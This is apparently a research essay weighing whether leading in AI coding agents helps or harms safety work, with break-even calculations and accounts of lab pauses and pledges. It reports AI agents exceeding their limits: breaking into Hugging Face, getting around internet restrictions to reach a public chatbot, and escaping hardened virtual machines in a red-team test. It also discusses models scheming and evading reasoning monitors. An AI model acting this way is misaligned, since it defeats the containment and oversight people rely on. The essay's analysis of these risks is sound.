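Greenblatt and Stastny would hand work over to AI systems that are only slightly above the minimum ability for the job and whose work is no better than that of the best human experts. Such systems might run more than 30 times as fast as people, so progress would still be rapid. Smarter systems are more likely to scheme, harder to oversee and better able to seize power. Greenblatt and Stastny admit that nobody knows exactly which skills handoff requires. The link between scale and scheming is also uncertain. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would let developers prepare each example more carefully and avoid accidentally rewarding bad behaviour.

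People who would rather hand safety work to weaker AI systems want conceptual skill to improve faster than general ability. A company that plans such a handoff has to keep building more capable models until even their weakest necessary skill is good enough. If that skill is conceptual reasoning, the models may by then be far better at coding and hacking than the work requires.

Suppose handoff requires a conceptual score of 60 and that, without extra training, a model's conceptual score is always 10 points below its general score. The company would need a model with a general score of 70. If extra training adds 5 conceptual points, a general score of 65 is enough. Even if half of that gain also improves scheming, the model would scheme only as well as an ordinary model with a general score of 67.5, which is still worse than one with a score of 70.

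This benefit depends on the company stopping early. If it continues to 70 anyway, the extra training gives it a model that is as good at scheming as an ordinary model at 72.5. The benefit also shrinks if people never hand the research over to the AI, because progress is then limited by how fast they can check its work, and better conceptual reasoning from the AI adds less.

### Measuring and training conceptual skill

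Cooper and colleagues combined three tests into one index, with the main test counting for 60% and the other two for 20% each. In the main test, a model rates 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and its ratings are compared with those of experts. This avoids having to know which conclusions are correct. The second test checks consistency. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to A and B together than to A alone. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many about situations where someone can predict the model's choice or where the model deals with near copies of itself.

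In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. The practical ceiling is about 91, because experts disagree with one another and even an ideal model would score only about 85 on the main test.

The rankings suggest that conceptual skill is partly separate from general ability. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside benchmarks, but each company had another model that scored higher on this index. Still, the index scores of companies' most capable models have risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, so conceptual skill has been improving along with general ability.

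*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* shows how much a model can improve with a small amount of expert data. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on a few hundred expert ratings of critiques from the main test. The model learned to give a rating from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data. On critiques it hadn't seen, the trained model closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8.

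Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques, especially those written by AI. In one of the five divisions, the original model gave 29% of the worst AI-written critiques a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, while the trained model scored none of them that high. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't merely memorised their phrasing. The researchers trained one version for four times as long, on only 262 critiques. Its error, a weighted measure of how often it ranks two critiques in the wrong order, fell from 0.111 to 0.053.

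These results support the claim that conceptual skill is neglected and fairly easy to improve. But they concern judging arguments, which is easier than producing good ones. The researchers would next train other models to satisfy the judge, and they expect those models to exploit its weaknesses.

The experiment also didn't measure whether the trained model got better at coding or machine-learning research, which would matter most for s/c. Giving both versions the same research tasks would test this with little effort. Testing how well each version evades monitoring would show whether the training also helps a model to scheme.

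### Whether the gains would spread

In an online debate in 2026, one critic argued that many of the same weaknesses in AI models limit both alignment research and capabilities research. Models reason badly about messy concepts, have poor judgement about what to believe, and are unreliable when nobody can supply the right answer. Fixing these faults would help a safety researcher decide which threat to study, but also help a capabilities researcher decide which design to try.

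A forecast by the forum writer ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, suggests that the effect on capabilities research could be large. It distinguishes the skill of predicting whether a small experiment will work at full scale, which researchers can test, from the skill of judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to test. In the main scenario, AI improves at the second skill by half a standard deviation for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029. If AI improves at the second skill as fast as at the first, by three standard deviations a year, the date moves to June 2027.

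Losing 20 months would be very bad for safety. But the comparison assumes a sixfold difference in how fast the skill improves, and the skill is judgement about AI experiments, which better reasoning about ethics might barely affect.

The critic also worries that companies will copy any technique that works. Telling a model "let's think step by step" once looked like a harmless way to get better answers. It worked on many kinds of problems and helped inspire reasoning models, which made AI much more capable. If safety researchers found a way to bring out a model's philosophical ability, a company could try the same method to bring out its ability to design new models.

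A defender who has worked on a decision-theory dataset agrees that techniques tend to spread, and so prefers to work on data. Researchers could record philosophers' discussions, build tests, or write the questions and marking instructions that existing training methods need to work for philosophy. According to the defender, capabilities researchers often say that a philosophy dataset is too far from models' actual uses to help much. Teaching models to reason at length and to follow instructions had broad effects, but the defender regards these as exceptions. A speaker of Ainu, an endangered language of Japan, could teach a model to debate ethics in Ainu without improving its ability to do so in English.

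The defender also thinks that creativity in AI research has little to do with philosophy. In mathematics or AI research, a company can train a model to have original ideas by generating a billion attempts and rewarding the one that works. This doesn't work in philosophy, because nobody can reliably pick out the one good idea. So a company that wants more inventive AI researchers has much better things to train on than philosophy.

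The reply is most convincing for questions about values, such as what an aligned AI should aim for, because a better answer to that question doesn't help anyone predict the result of an experiment. It is less convincing for forecasting and strategy, which depend on predicting what will happen. Even the critic accepts that narrow philosophical skills would probably help alignment more than they would help AI research. The critic is more worried about AI getting better in general at reasoning about questions without clear answers, which might help it invent new model designs. Developers who want to help alignment more than AI research should therefore prefer narrow training, although it would provide less of the broad judgement that Greenblatt and Stastny want.

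### Whether outsiders add anything

Some spillover might be harmless if companies were going to make the same gains anyway. They already work extremely hard to improve AI research skill. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic as evidence that the company has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The defender argues that a small group with a philosophy dataset can add little to an effort of that size.

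Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes him as saying that others would increasingly have developed the method anyway, and that safety research generally contributes only a small part of total capabilities progress. The essay calls this argument dangerous and says the harm is much greater than it may appear.

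Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, questions the assumption that capabilities researchers have already thought of whatever outsiders might suggest. Some problems have so many parts and links to other fields that even experts leave promising approaches unexplored, and Cameron D. considers understanding intelligence one of them. This is a good reason to be cautious about new ideas and techniques, but it applies less to a collection of expert ratings on moral philosophy.

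The critic in the online debate sees a contradiction in the optimists' position. The optimists say that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because companies have neglected it, and that spillover doesn't matter because companies have already made all the easy gains in capabilities. But if the two sets of skills overlap, an easy gain in conceptual reasoning should bring an easy gain in capabilities too.

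The defender gives an example in which these claims are compatible. Older Claude models sometimes made absurd mistakes on decision-theory questions, such as treating zero as greater than one. The defender doesn't remember them failing like this on other subjects. The models could already do the arithmetic but didn't always apply it in philosophical discussions, and training on a few examples would presumably have fixed this. Such training is easy and relies on a skill that capabilities research also uses, but it doesn't make the model better at arithmetic.

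This answers the charge of contradiction only for training that teaches a model to apply a skill it already has. The Qwen experiment may be an example, since its researchers concluded that the model had conceptual ability that earlier training had failed to bring out. Training that creates a new general skill would be harder to defend this way.

Outsiders also do less good if companies would soon have made the same gains. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to approach the ceiling of the main test in about a year. If ordinary progress takes them there, selective training mostly makes conceptual skill arrive some months earlier. That could still be valuable to a company about to hand over its safety research, because it may have only a few months.

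### Trust and scheming

The critic thinks trust is scarcer than skill. Models still flatter users and are sometimes dishonest, and developers can't reliably prevent either. A company couldn't safely hand its alignment research to a brilliant model that might mislead it. The critic expects research skill to come with general progress, and would rather people worked on trust directly. For instance, they could try to stop models from recognising safety tests, so that the results better predict how models behave elsewhere.

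The defender replies that current models are aligned well enough for more skill to be useful now. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 helps much more with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 did. This is a good reason to improve conceptual skill while people still check the results, but a weaker reason to expect a safe handoff, where the company has to rely on work nobody has checked.

The most serious objection is that better conceptual reasoning could make models less trustworthy. williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming. A model that reasons better about its own goals may notice that they conflict with its developer's and begin to act on that conflict consistently. People would then have less time to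 get useful work out of narrower, safer systems.

The essay that williawa criticises called this a much more important drawback than the effect on the pace of AI, but expected safety to benefit more than scheming. The defender in the online debate has a similar concern, that a small project could accidentally make models much better at finding flaws in the measures that contain them. Companies already train AI research skill, so outsiders can't change it much, but nobody is deliberately training models to find these flaws.

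In the illustration where a company can stop at a general score of 65, each added point of conceptual skill brought half a point of scheming ability. The company benefits as long as this ratio is below one, but williawa in effect argues that it is above one. If it were 1.2, the 5 added points of conceptual skill would bring 6 points of scheming ability, and the company would end up with the equivalent of a 71, slightly worse than the 70 it started with.

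Nobody has measured this figure. One reason to expect it to be below one is that a scheming model also has to hide its plans, often from monitors that read its written reasoning, and philosophical training does little to teach that. These monitors are also a reason to start the training soon, while models still do most of their complicated thinking in readable text. But williawa is concerned with the wish to scheme as well as the ability, and training that gave a well-behaved model a reason to scheme would be a problem even if it barely changed the model's ability to do so.

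### What this means for a lead in coding

Both sides of the debate regard AI research skill as a poor target for selective improvement. The critic objects because it speeds up capabilities research. The defender objects mainly because companies already train it so hard that others can add little, and advises people who want to help alignment to work on something else. MacAskill goes further and would restrict training runs that aim at this skill. Greenblatt and Stastny include AI research skill among the requirements for handoff, but expect general capabilities to advance by default. A lead in coding therefore provides something that safety work needs but would probably get anyway.

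A small outside group whose work spills over into capabilities research can say that it adds almost nothing to what companies are already doing. A company that leads in coding can't use that excuse as easily, because it is one of those companies and leads only by having added something its rivals don't yet have. The more its coding lead matters, the harder it is to dismiss the lead's effect on capabilities research.

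The argument for selective improvement would support a lead in conceptual reasoning more naturally than a lead in coding. A frontier company is well placed to pursue one because it has the strongest models and can change how it trains them. Anthropic worked with Redwood Research on the index, and Anthropic's Opus 5 had the top score. Coding agents could run the training experiments, but the slow part is getting reliable expert judgements. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments in the main test. After several people had rated each argument in a validation set of only about 50, the set took another seven or eight hours of discussion, which better code does little to shorten.

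Pursuing a lead in coding might even hold back other skills that safety work needs. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* asks whether current methods of improving mathematics and coding are destroying models' philosophical ability. If they are, a version of the model from partway through training could be better at conceptual work than the finished one. These methods are unlikely to be destroying that ability, because conceptual scores have risen steadily since late 2024, while companies were training models intensively on mathematics and code. But they may still be slowing its growth, since conceptual skill might have risen faster under different training. A company could check by testing saved versions of its models from several stages of training.

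Security work is the main exception because it requires coding skill. For security, the case for leading in coding skill depends on giving defenders access first, not on advancing safety-useful skills on their own.

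## What being first adds and what it costs

Safety researchers can rent a coding agent from whichever company builds it, so the benefit of coding agents to safety work is different from the benefit of leading in them. Estimating the value of a lead means supposing that a rival has the best coding model and asking what the safety-focused company's researchers would lose by renting that model or using a slightly worse one of their own.

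### What the leading company gets

The most obvious benefit of being first is time with models that nobody outside the company can use yet. In March 2026, Anthropic polled its research staff about working with Mythos Preview, before announcing the model in April. During such a period, the company's safety researchers may have a better agent than safety researchers anywhere else, but its capabilities researchers have the same agent unless the company withholds it from them.

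The leader can also study its own model's weights and early versions. For example, the experiment in which Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8 needed a copy that customers couldn't buy. But a company with the second-best coding model has the same access to its own models, so this is a reason to be first only if some safety problems appear in the leading model well before they appear in the second-best one.

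Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being first also helps a company influence its rivals. When recruits join because of some responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, though to some extent for others too. But he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

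A recent exchange suggests that influence doesn't depend heavily on leading. When OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of OpenAI's best model on a widely used index. Kaplan still followed OpenAI's example by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and called OpenAI's disclosure a valuable contribution.

### What everyone else can use

Researchers who need a model's weights can download an open model, but it is likely to be worse than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as each major open model to when the open model's weights became public. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. The gap grows by a day each day until a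 better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

These gaps used to be longer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four benchmarks and found that open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, until July 2024. They matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, that December.

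Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic's staff use a model for a month before its release, they are about four months ahead of someone who depends on open weights. But researchers who only need an agent to write code and run experiments can rent the closed model on release day, so they are only one month behind. A rival developer is in between. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

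### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how quickly the cost of a lead can exceed its benefit. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers, who work at twice their normal speed with the agents that everyone can use. The company's new coding model raises this to three times normal speed, and nobody else has anything as good for four months. Counting in researcher-months, where one is what a person does in a month without AI, the lead adds:

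200 × (3 − 2) × 4 = 800 researcher-months

Now suppose the lead also speeds up capabilities research, so that dangerous capability arrives one month sooner. Every safety researcher in the world loses a month of preparation. If there are 1,000 of them, including the company's 200, and by then all of them work at triple speed, the loss is:

1,000 × 3 × 1 = 3,000 researcher-months

Safety is 2,200 researcher-months worse off. The lead breaks even if it brings dangerous capability closer by only 800/3,000 of a month, or about eight days. In general:

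break-even acceleration in months = (N × u × T) / (F × v)

N is the number of safety researchers at the leading company, u is the extra speed they gain, and T is how many months they have the model to themselves. F is the number of safety researchers in the whole field, and v is how fast they work at the end. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Researcher-months gained | Researcher-months lost per month of acceleration | Break-even |
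|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 3,000 | 8 days |
| Exclusive access lasts one month | 200 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| Exclusive access lasts a year | 2,400 | 3,000 | 24 days |
| The whole field works at ten times normal speed by the end | 800 | 10,000 | 2 days |
| The company employs 800 of the 1,000 researchers | 3,200 | 3,000 | 32 days |
| The company shares the model with all 1,000 researchers | 4,000 | 3,000 | 41 days |

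Only the last two changes make the lead worth a full month of acceleration. Sharing the model helps most, because the whole field can then use it in the early months, instead of only a fifth of the field. The company would have to keep capabilities researchers elsewhere from using the model, much as Anthropic tried to give Mythos Preview to defenders before attackers had anything similar.

A better model can't reverse the result on its own. If the new model raises speed to v instead of 3, the company gains 800 × (v − 2) researcher-months, but the field loses a month worth 1,000 × v, which is larger for every value of v. The break-even point stays below 24 days however productive the model is, because the same agents would also have made the lost month more productive.

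The calculation gives research the same value whenever it happens. Early results can be worth more because other researchers build on them, which strengthens the case for leading. Research that must be done step by step weakens that case, because extra agents can't make up for lost calendar time.

### How many days a lead might cost

Nobody has measured how much sooner a lead in coding brings dangerous capabilities, but a forecast about delays gives a rough idea. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also said it would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable.

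Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. The six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. One likely reason for the small effect is that the company's other research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods. If the waiting period applies throughout the takeoff, when AI does more and more of its own development, it delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland gives wide uncertainty for the estimates of a longer waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and these six-week estimates are probably very uncertain too.

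These estimates are about slowing down, so applying them to a lead assumes that speeding up has the opposite effect. If it does, a lead that only moves one training run forward by six weeks loses about 200 to 300 researcher-months in the example, well below the 800 gained. A lead in which the company repeatedly starts using new models for capabilities research two weeks earlier loses about 1,400 to 2,800. Whether the lead helps safety then depends more on how soon the company uses its model to help build the next one than on when it trains the model.

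As Lotz describes it, the waiting period restricts only capabilities research, so safety staff could use a new model from the first day. A company that followed such a rule would keep much of the benefit of early access while reducing the drawbacks, though rivals could still hurry to catch up.

### How a coding lead could speed up rivals

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar agent, Codex CLI, in April, and Google followed with Gemini CLI in June. All three run in a terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. In December, Anthropic announced that Claude Code's sales had reached an annual rate of $1 billion within six months of its general release. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5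 trillion, the largest such sale in history.

The order of the releases is only weak evidence that Claude Code caused its rivals to move faster. Coding was already an obvious use for language models, and the startup Cognition had announced its coding agent Devin in March 2024. Two months is also a short time to build a product from nothing, so OpenAI and Google may already have had their agents well under way. Anthropic's success could still have led them to put more staff and computing power into coding, but showing this would take internal records of how they changed their plans after February 2025.

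The effect of revenue is easier to infer. A company that earns more from coding can buy more chips and run more experiments. High sales also show investors that coding agents make money, which helps competitors raise funds. The size of the effect depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. Customers who now pay Anthropic might have paid OpenAI for a slightly worse agent, in which case much of Anthropic's revenue is a transfer from one frontier developer to another.

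Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning in the summer of 2026, believes that the company significantly accelerated the AI race. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* says Anthropic did this by advancing the frontier and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. In Zarkesh's view, Anthropic also helped Chinese developers through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A coding lead makes distillation more attractive by offering a better model to copy. The letter contains no measurements, but Zarkesh was in a good position to see how Anthropic thought about competition and had since talked with many people at other labs.

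Zarkesh also says that Anthropic's aims changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. If this account is accurate, a cautious company may pursue a larger lead than it originally thought necessary, because each new lead gives it another position to defend.

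### Whether others would do the work anyway

A defender can accept the argument about imitation and still say that the acceleration is small, since rivals would soon have built the same agents. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that this overlooks compounding. On an exponential curve, a small advance now becomes a much larger difference in capability later, and the essay's graph shows the first lethal AI arriving much sooner as a result.

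One commenter objected that the "small" advance in the graph was equal to a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. The commenter also pointed out that compounding doesn't bring the date any closer than the original advance did. Suppose capability grows exponentially, so that C(t) = C₀e^(kt), and a discovery permanently multiplies it by 1 + g. Every later level of capability then arrives sooner by:

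ln(1 + g) / k

If capability doubles every year, a 1.5% gain brings the danger about eight days closer, whether the discovery comes now or in five years. Under this model, a company only has to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same advance.

Another commenter thought the essay might be right if growth were hyperbolic, meaning faster than exponential. For instance, if the growth rate is proportional to capability, then dC/dt = kC², and the time left before capability reaches a very high level is about 1/(kC₀), where C₀ is current capability. A 1.5% gain in capability shortens that time by about 1.5%. That is 27 days if five years remain but five days if one year remains, so early advances do the most harm. Growth like this is plausible when AI speeds up its own development, as coding and research agents do. The essay's warning is therefore most likely to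 hold in cases like a coding lead, even if its graph doesn't prove it.

According to the essay, many small accelerations also add up if everyone excuses their own. This is a particular problem in a race for first place. Suppose five companies compete for the coding lead, and each brings dangerous capability four days closer, which is below the eight-day break-even point. The field loses 20 days in total, or about 2,000 researcher-months, but gains only the 800 that come with the lead, because only one company can hold it.

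Acceleration might also be good if it reduces a capability overhang, meaning abilities that existing AI could show with better methods but that nobody has yet brought out. Paul Christiano worried that leaving an overhang in place would slow progress now and cause a more abrupt jump later, when people realised what their systems could do. By this reasoning, a safety-focused company that builds good coding agents early gives everyone more time to get used to them.

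The essay replies that nobody can cleanly separate closing an overhang from discovering a new capability. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, the step-by-step technique that later helped inspire reasoning models. For a few years, the technique was little known outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, and the essay argues that this obscurity drastically slowed progress. A critic in the comments asked for evidence of the slowdown.

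A commenter offered a more careful version, in which closing an overhang is clearly good if two conditions hold. First, it must be extremely likely that someone will close it eventually. Second, closing it early must have no lasting effect on later capabilities. The commenter imagined a button that delivers half of the remaining capabilities research at once, then stops all such research until the date when that half would otherwise have been finished. Pressing it would give people years to study advanced AI without shortening the overall timeline. Coding agents probably meet the first condition, but they fail the second because companies immediately use them to build better models.

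### Anthropic's position on pausing

If acceleration is harmful, the leading company could pause, but Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one lab, though possible immediately, would accomplish much less than a joint one. It would mostly change which company leads, without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks the world lacks. A useful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic considers this possible in principle but very hard, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and a lab that cheats could take the lead.

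This argument depends on how much more careful the leader is than the company behind it. Giving up the lead could be a disaster if the runner-up is reckless, but little is lost if it is about as careful as the leader. Zarkesh thinks this gives Anthropic a motive to think badly of its competitors, because thinking well of them would make its own acceleration harder to justify on safety grounds. This is a good reason to have people outside the company compare the developers' safety practices.

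By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted developers to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time had too little in common with dangerous ones. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

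That is a strong argument for pacing, but it weakens the case for hurrying to lead. If today's models already offer more to study than researchers can get through, having the next model a few months before anyone else helps less.

In the November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Anthropic had by then decided to delay its own pretraining from November to January, without waiting for other companies to do the same. The main purpose was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial when American rivals are so close.

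Such a delay is easier for a company with a lead. A company three months ahead can wait six weeks and still be about six weeks ahead, while one level with its rivals would fall behind. Delaying may be the best safety use of a lead, since it gives safety researchers everywhere more time instead of giving one company's researchers better tools. But it postpones danger only if the leader would have reached it first, and for no longer than rivals need to catch up.

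Lifland rejects Anthropic's reasoning more fundamentally. He and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. They think making the risk very small will take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, a few months' lead in coding wouldn't provide enough time, and would be useful mainly insofar as it helps reach an agreement.

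### The accusation of racing

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse the company of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

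More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, including Nobel and Turing prize winners, alignment researchers such as Nate Soares, and people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. This unusual mix shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the signatories are very unlikely to agree on how fast AI should advance. The statement also gives no estimate of how much Anthropic has accelerated the field.

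The Center says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Shareholders who paid for that advantage will probably expect the company to keep it, which could make it harder to give up part of the lead later, even when doing so would help safety. The Center also criticises the company for dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally.

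Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly. The closest thing to a reply is Amodei's essay of 30 November. In it, he describes the Race to the Top as setting an example that market pressure leads other companies to follow, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits many mistakes but says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

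If Amodei means this literally, he has abandoned the simplest argument for a coding lead, that the safest company should get there first. The remaining argument is that a lead gives Anthropic influence, which has to be large enough to outweigh the acceleration. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its safety research, its outside evaluators and the recent delay, but still finds its overall effect hard to justify, partly because, in Zarkesh's view, its hostility toward competitors and China has held back cooperation that could slow everyone down.

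In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) considers the common defence that AI companies can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He is unsure what the right thing to do is in that situation, but he is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also has a greater duty to do everything they can to change the situation.

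## Whether the added labour goes to safety

A company that leads in research agents also decides what they work on. Even if an agent is equally useful to safety and to capabilities research, the field that gets more agents for its size speeds up more. The lead can therefore help or harm safety, depending on how the company divides its agents between the two fields.

### How much the share matters

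Suppose a lab has 200 safety researchers and 1,800 capabilities researchers, and its new agents do the work of another 2,000 people. Each agent comes with the chips it needs for experiments, and research speed is proportional to labour in both fields. As in the earlier illustration, at today's pace safety work needs 48 months and dangerous capability is 60 months away. For simplicity, assume there are no other labs.

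| Share of agents and compute given to safety | Safety speed-up (s) | Capabilities speed-up (c) | Safety ready (months) | Dangerous capability (months) | Safety's margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.50 | 2.06 | 32.0 | 29.2 | −2.8 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 3.00 | 1.89 | 16.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 1.56 | 8.0 | 38.6 | 30.6 |

If the lab assigns 10% of its agents to safety, it divides them as it already divides its people, so safety and capabilities research both double their speed. Below about 6%, safety work finishes too late. Raising the share from 5% to 20% doubles the speed of safety work but slows capabilities research by only 8%, because the safety team is so small.

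Real gains would be smaller, because some work is serial and people need time to check results. If speed rises only with the square root of labour, moving from 5% to 20% multiplies s/c by about 1.5 instead of 2.2. If another lab would reach dangerous capability first, the leader can speed up safety work by changing its own division of labour, but it can't postpone the danger.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

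In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI smarter than people. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never got close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Managers set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't comment, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Tech Brew reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest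 hardware.

The wording of the promise was part of the problem. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 5% a year, 20% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, and the company's supply then doubled every year. OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team 5 units a year for four years, but the team's share of the supply would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

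The team also depended on Sutskever's standing in the company. He voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Most of the sources said the shortage then got worse, though one said it had existed from the start. Outsiders have little reason to rely on a share that lasts only as long as a senior person can argue for it.

### Promises to pause, and pauses

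Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Such a commitment gives a lab a commercial reason to move people and chips to safety, because it can't train its next model until the safeguards are ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It still chose to delay pretraining in November, but outsiders can't count on it making the same choice again.

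OpenAI paused twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the August pause to a break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents and to early tests suggesting that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company said its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

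Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. The company didn't say how many people or chips it moved. Many Astra projects had to wait for more secure computing environments, and OpenAI said safety and alignment projects would restart first. For a while, some alignment researchers could probably use the new model when capabilities researchers couldn't.

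The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. An agent in a training run had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

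OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. People who favour leading in AI coding hope that advanced coding skill will be used this way, but much of this work went into containing the danger that the same models had created.

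Both pauses were responses to incidents, and neither committed OpenAI to giving safety a lasting share of its labour. OpenAI's later paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a more regular check, in which developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A lab that can't proceed without good documentation has a reason to staff the work properly, if someone is willing to reject a weak case.

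Current figures for safety staff and compute are scarce. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, so if running a group of agents takes 100 chips, watching them takes about another 20. This figure is not the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to safety research. Monitoring makes capabilities research safer, but it doesn't give alignment researchers any more chips for their own experiments.

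### Safety work first for a month

A lab could reserve each new model for safety work during its first month. Anthropic plans a shorter version of this, a 14-day wait before using a frontier model for capabilities research.

Capabilities researchers could still use the old model while they waited, so the progress lost depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose they work at twice their normal speed with the old model and three times with the new one. In a month of waiting, they would do two months' worth of normal work instead of three. They would need ten days with the new model to make up the difference. With three new models a year, the lab would lose about a month of capabilities progress a year.

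Safety researchers would gain that time if the lab would otherwise have been first to reach dangerous capability. In the earlier break-even example, with 1,000 safety researchers working at triple speed, each ten-day delay adds the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-months at normal speed.

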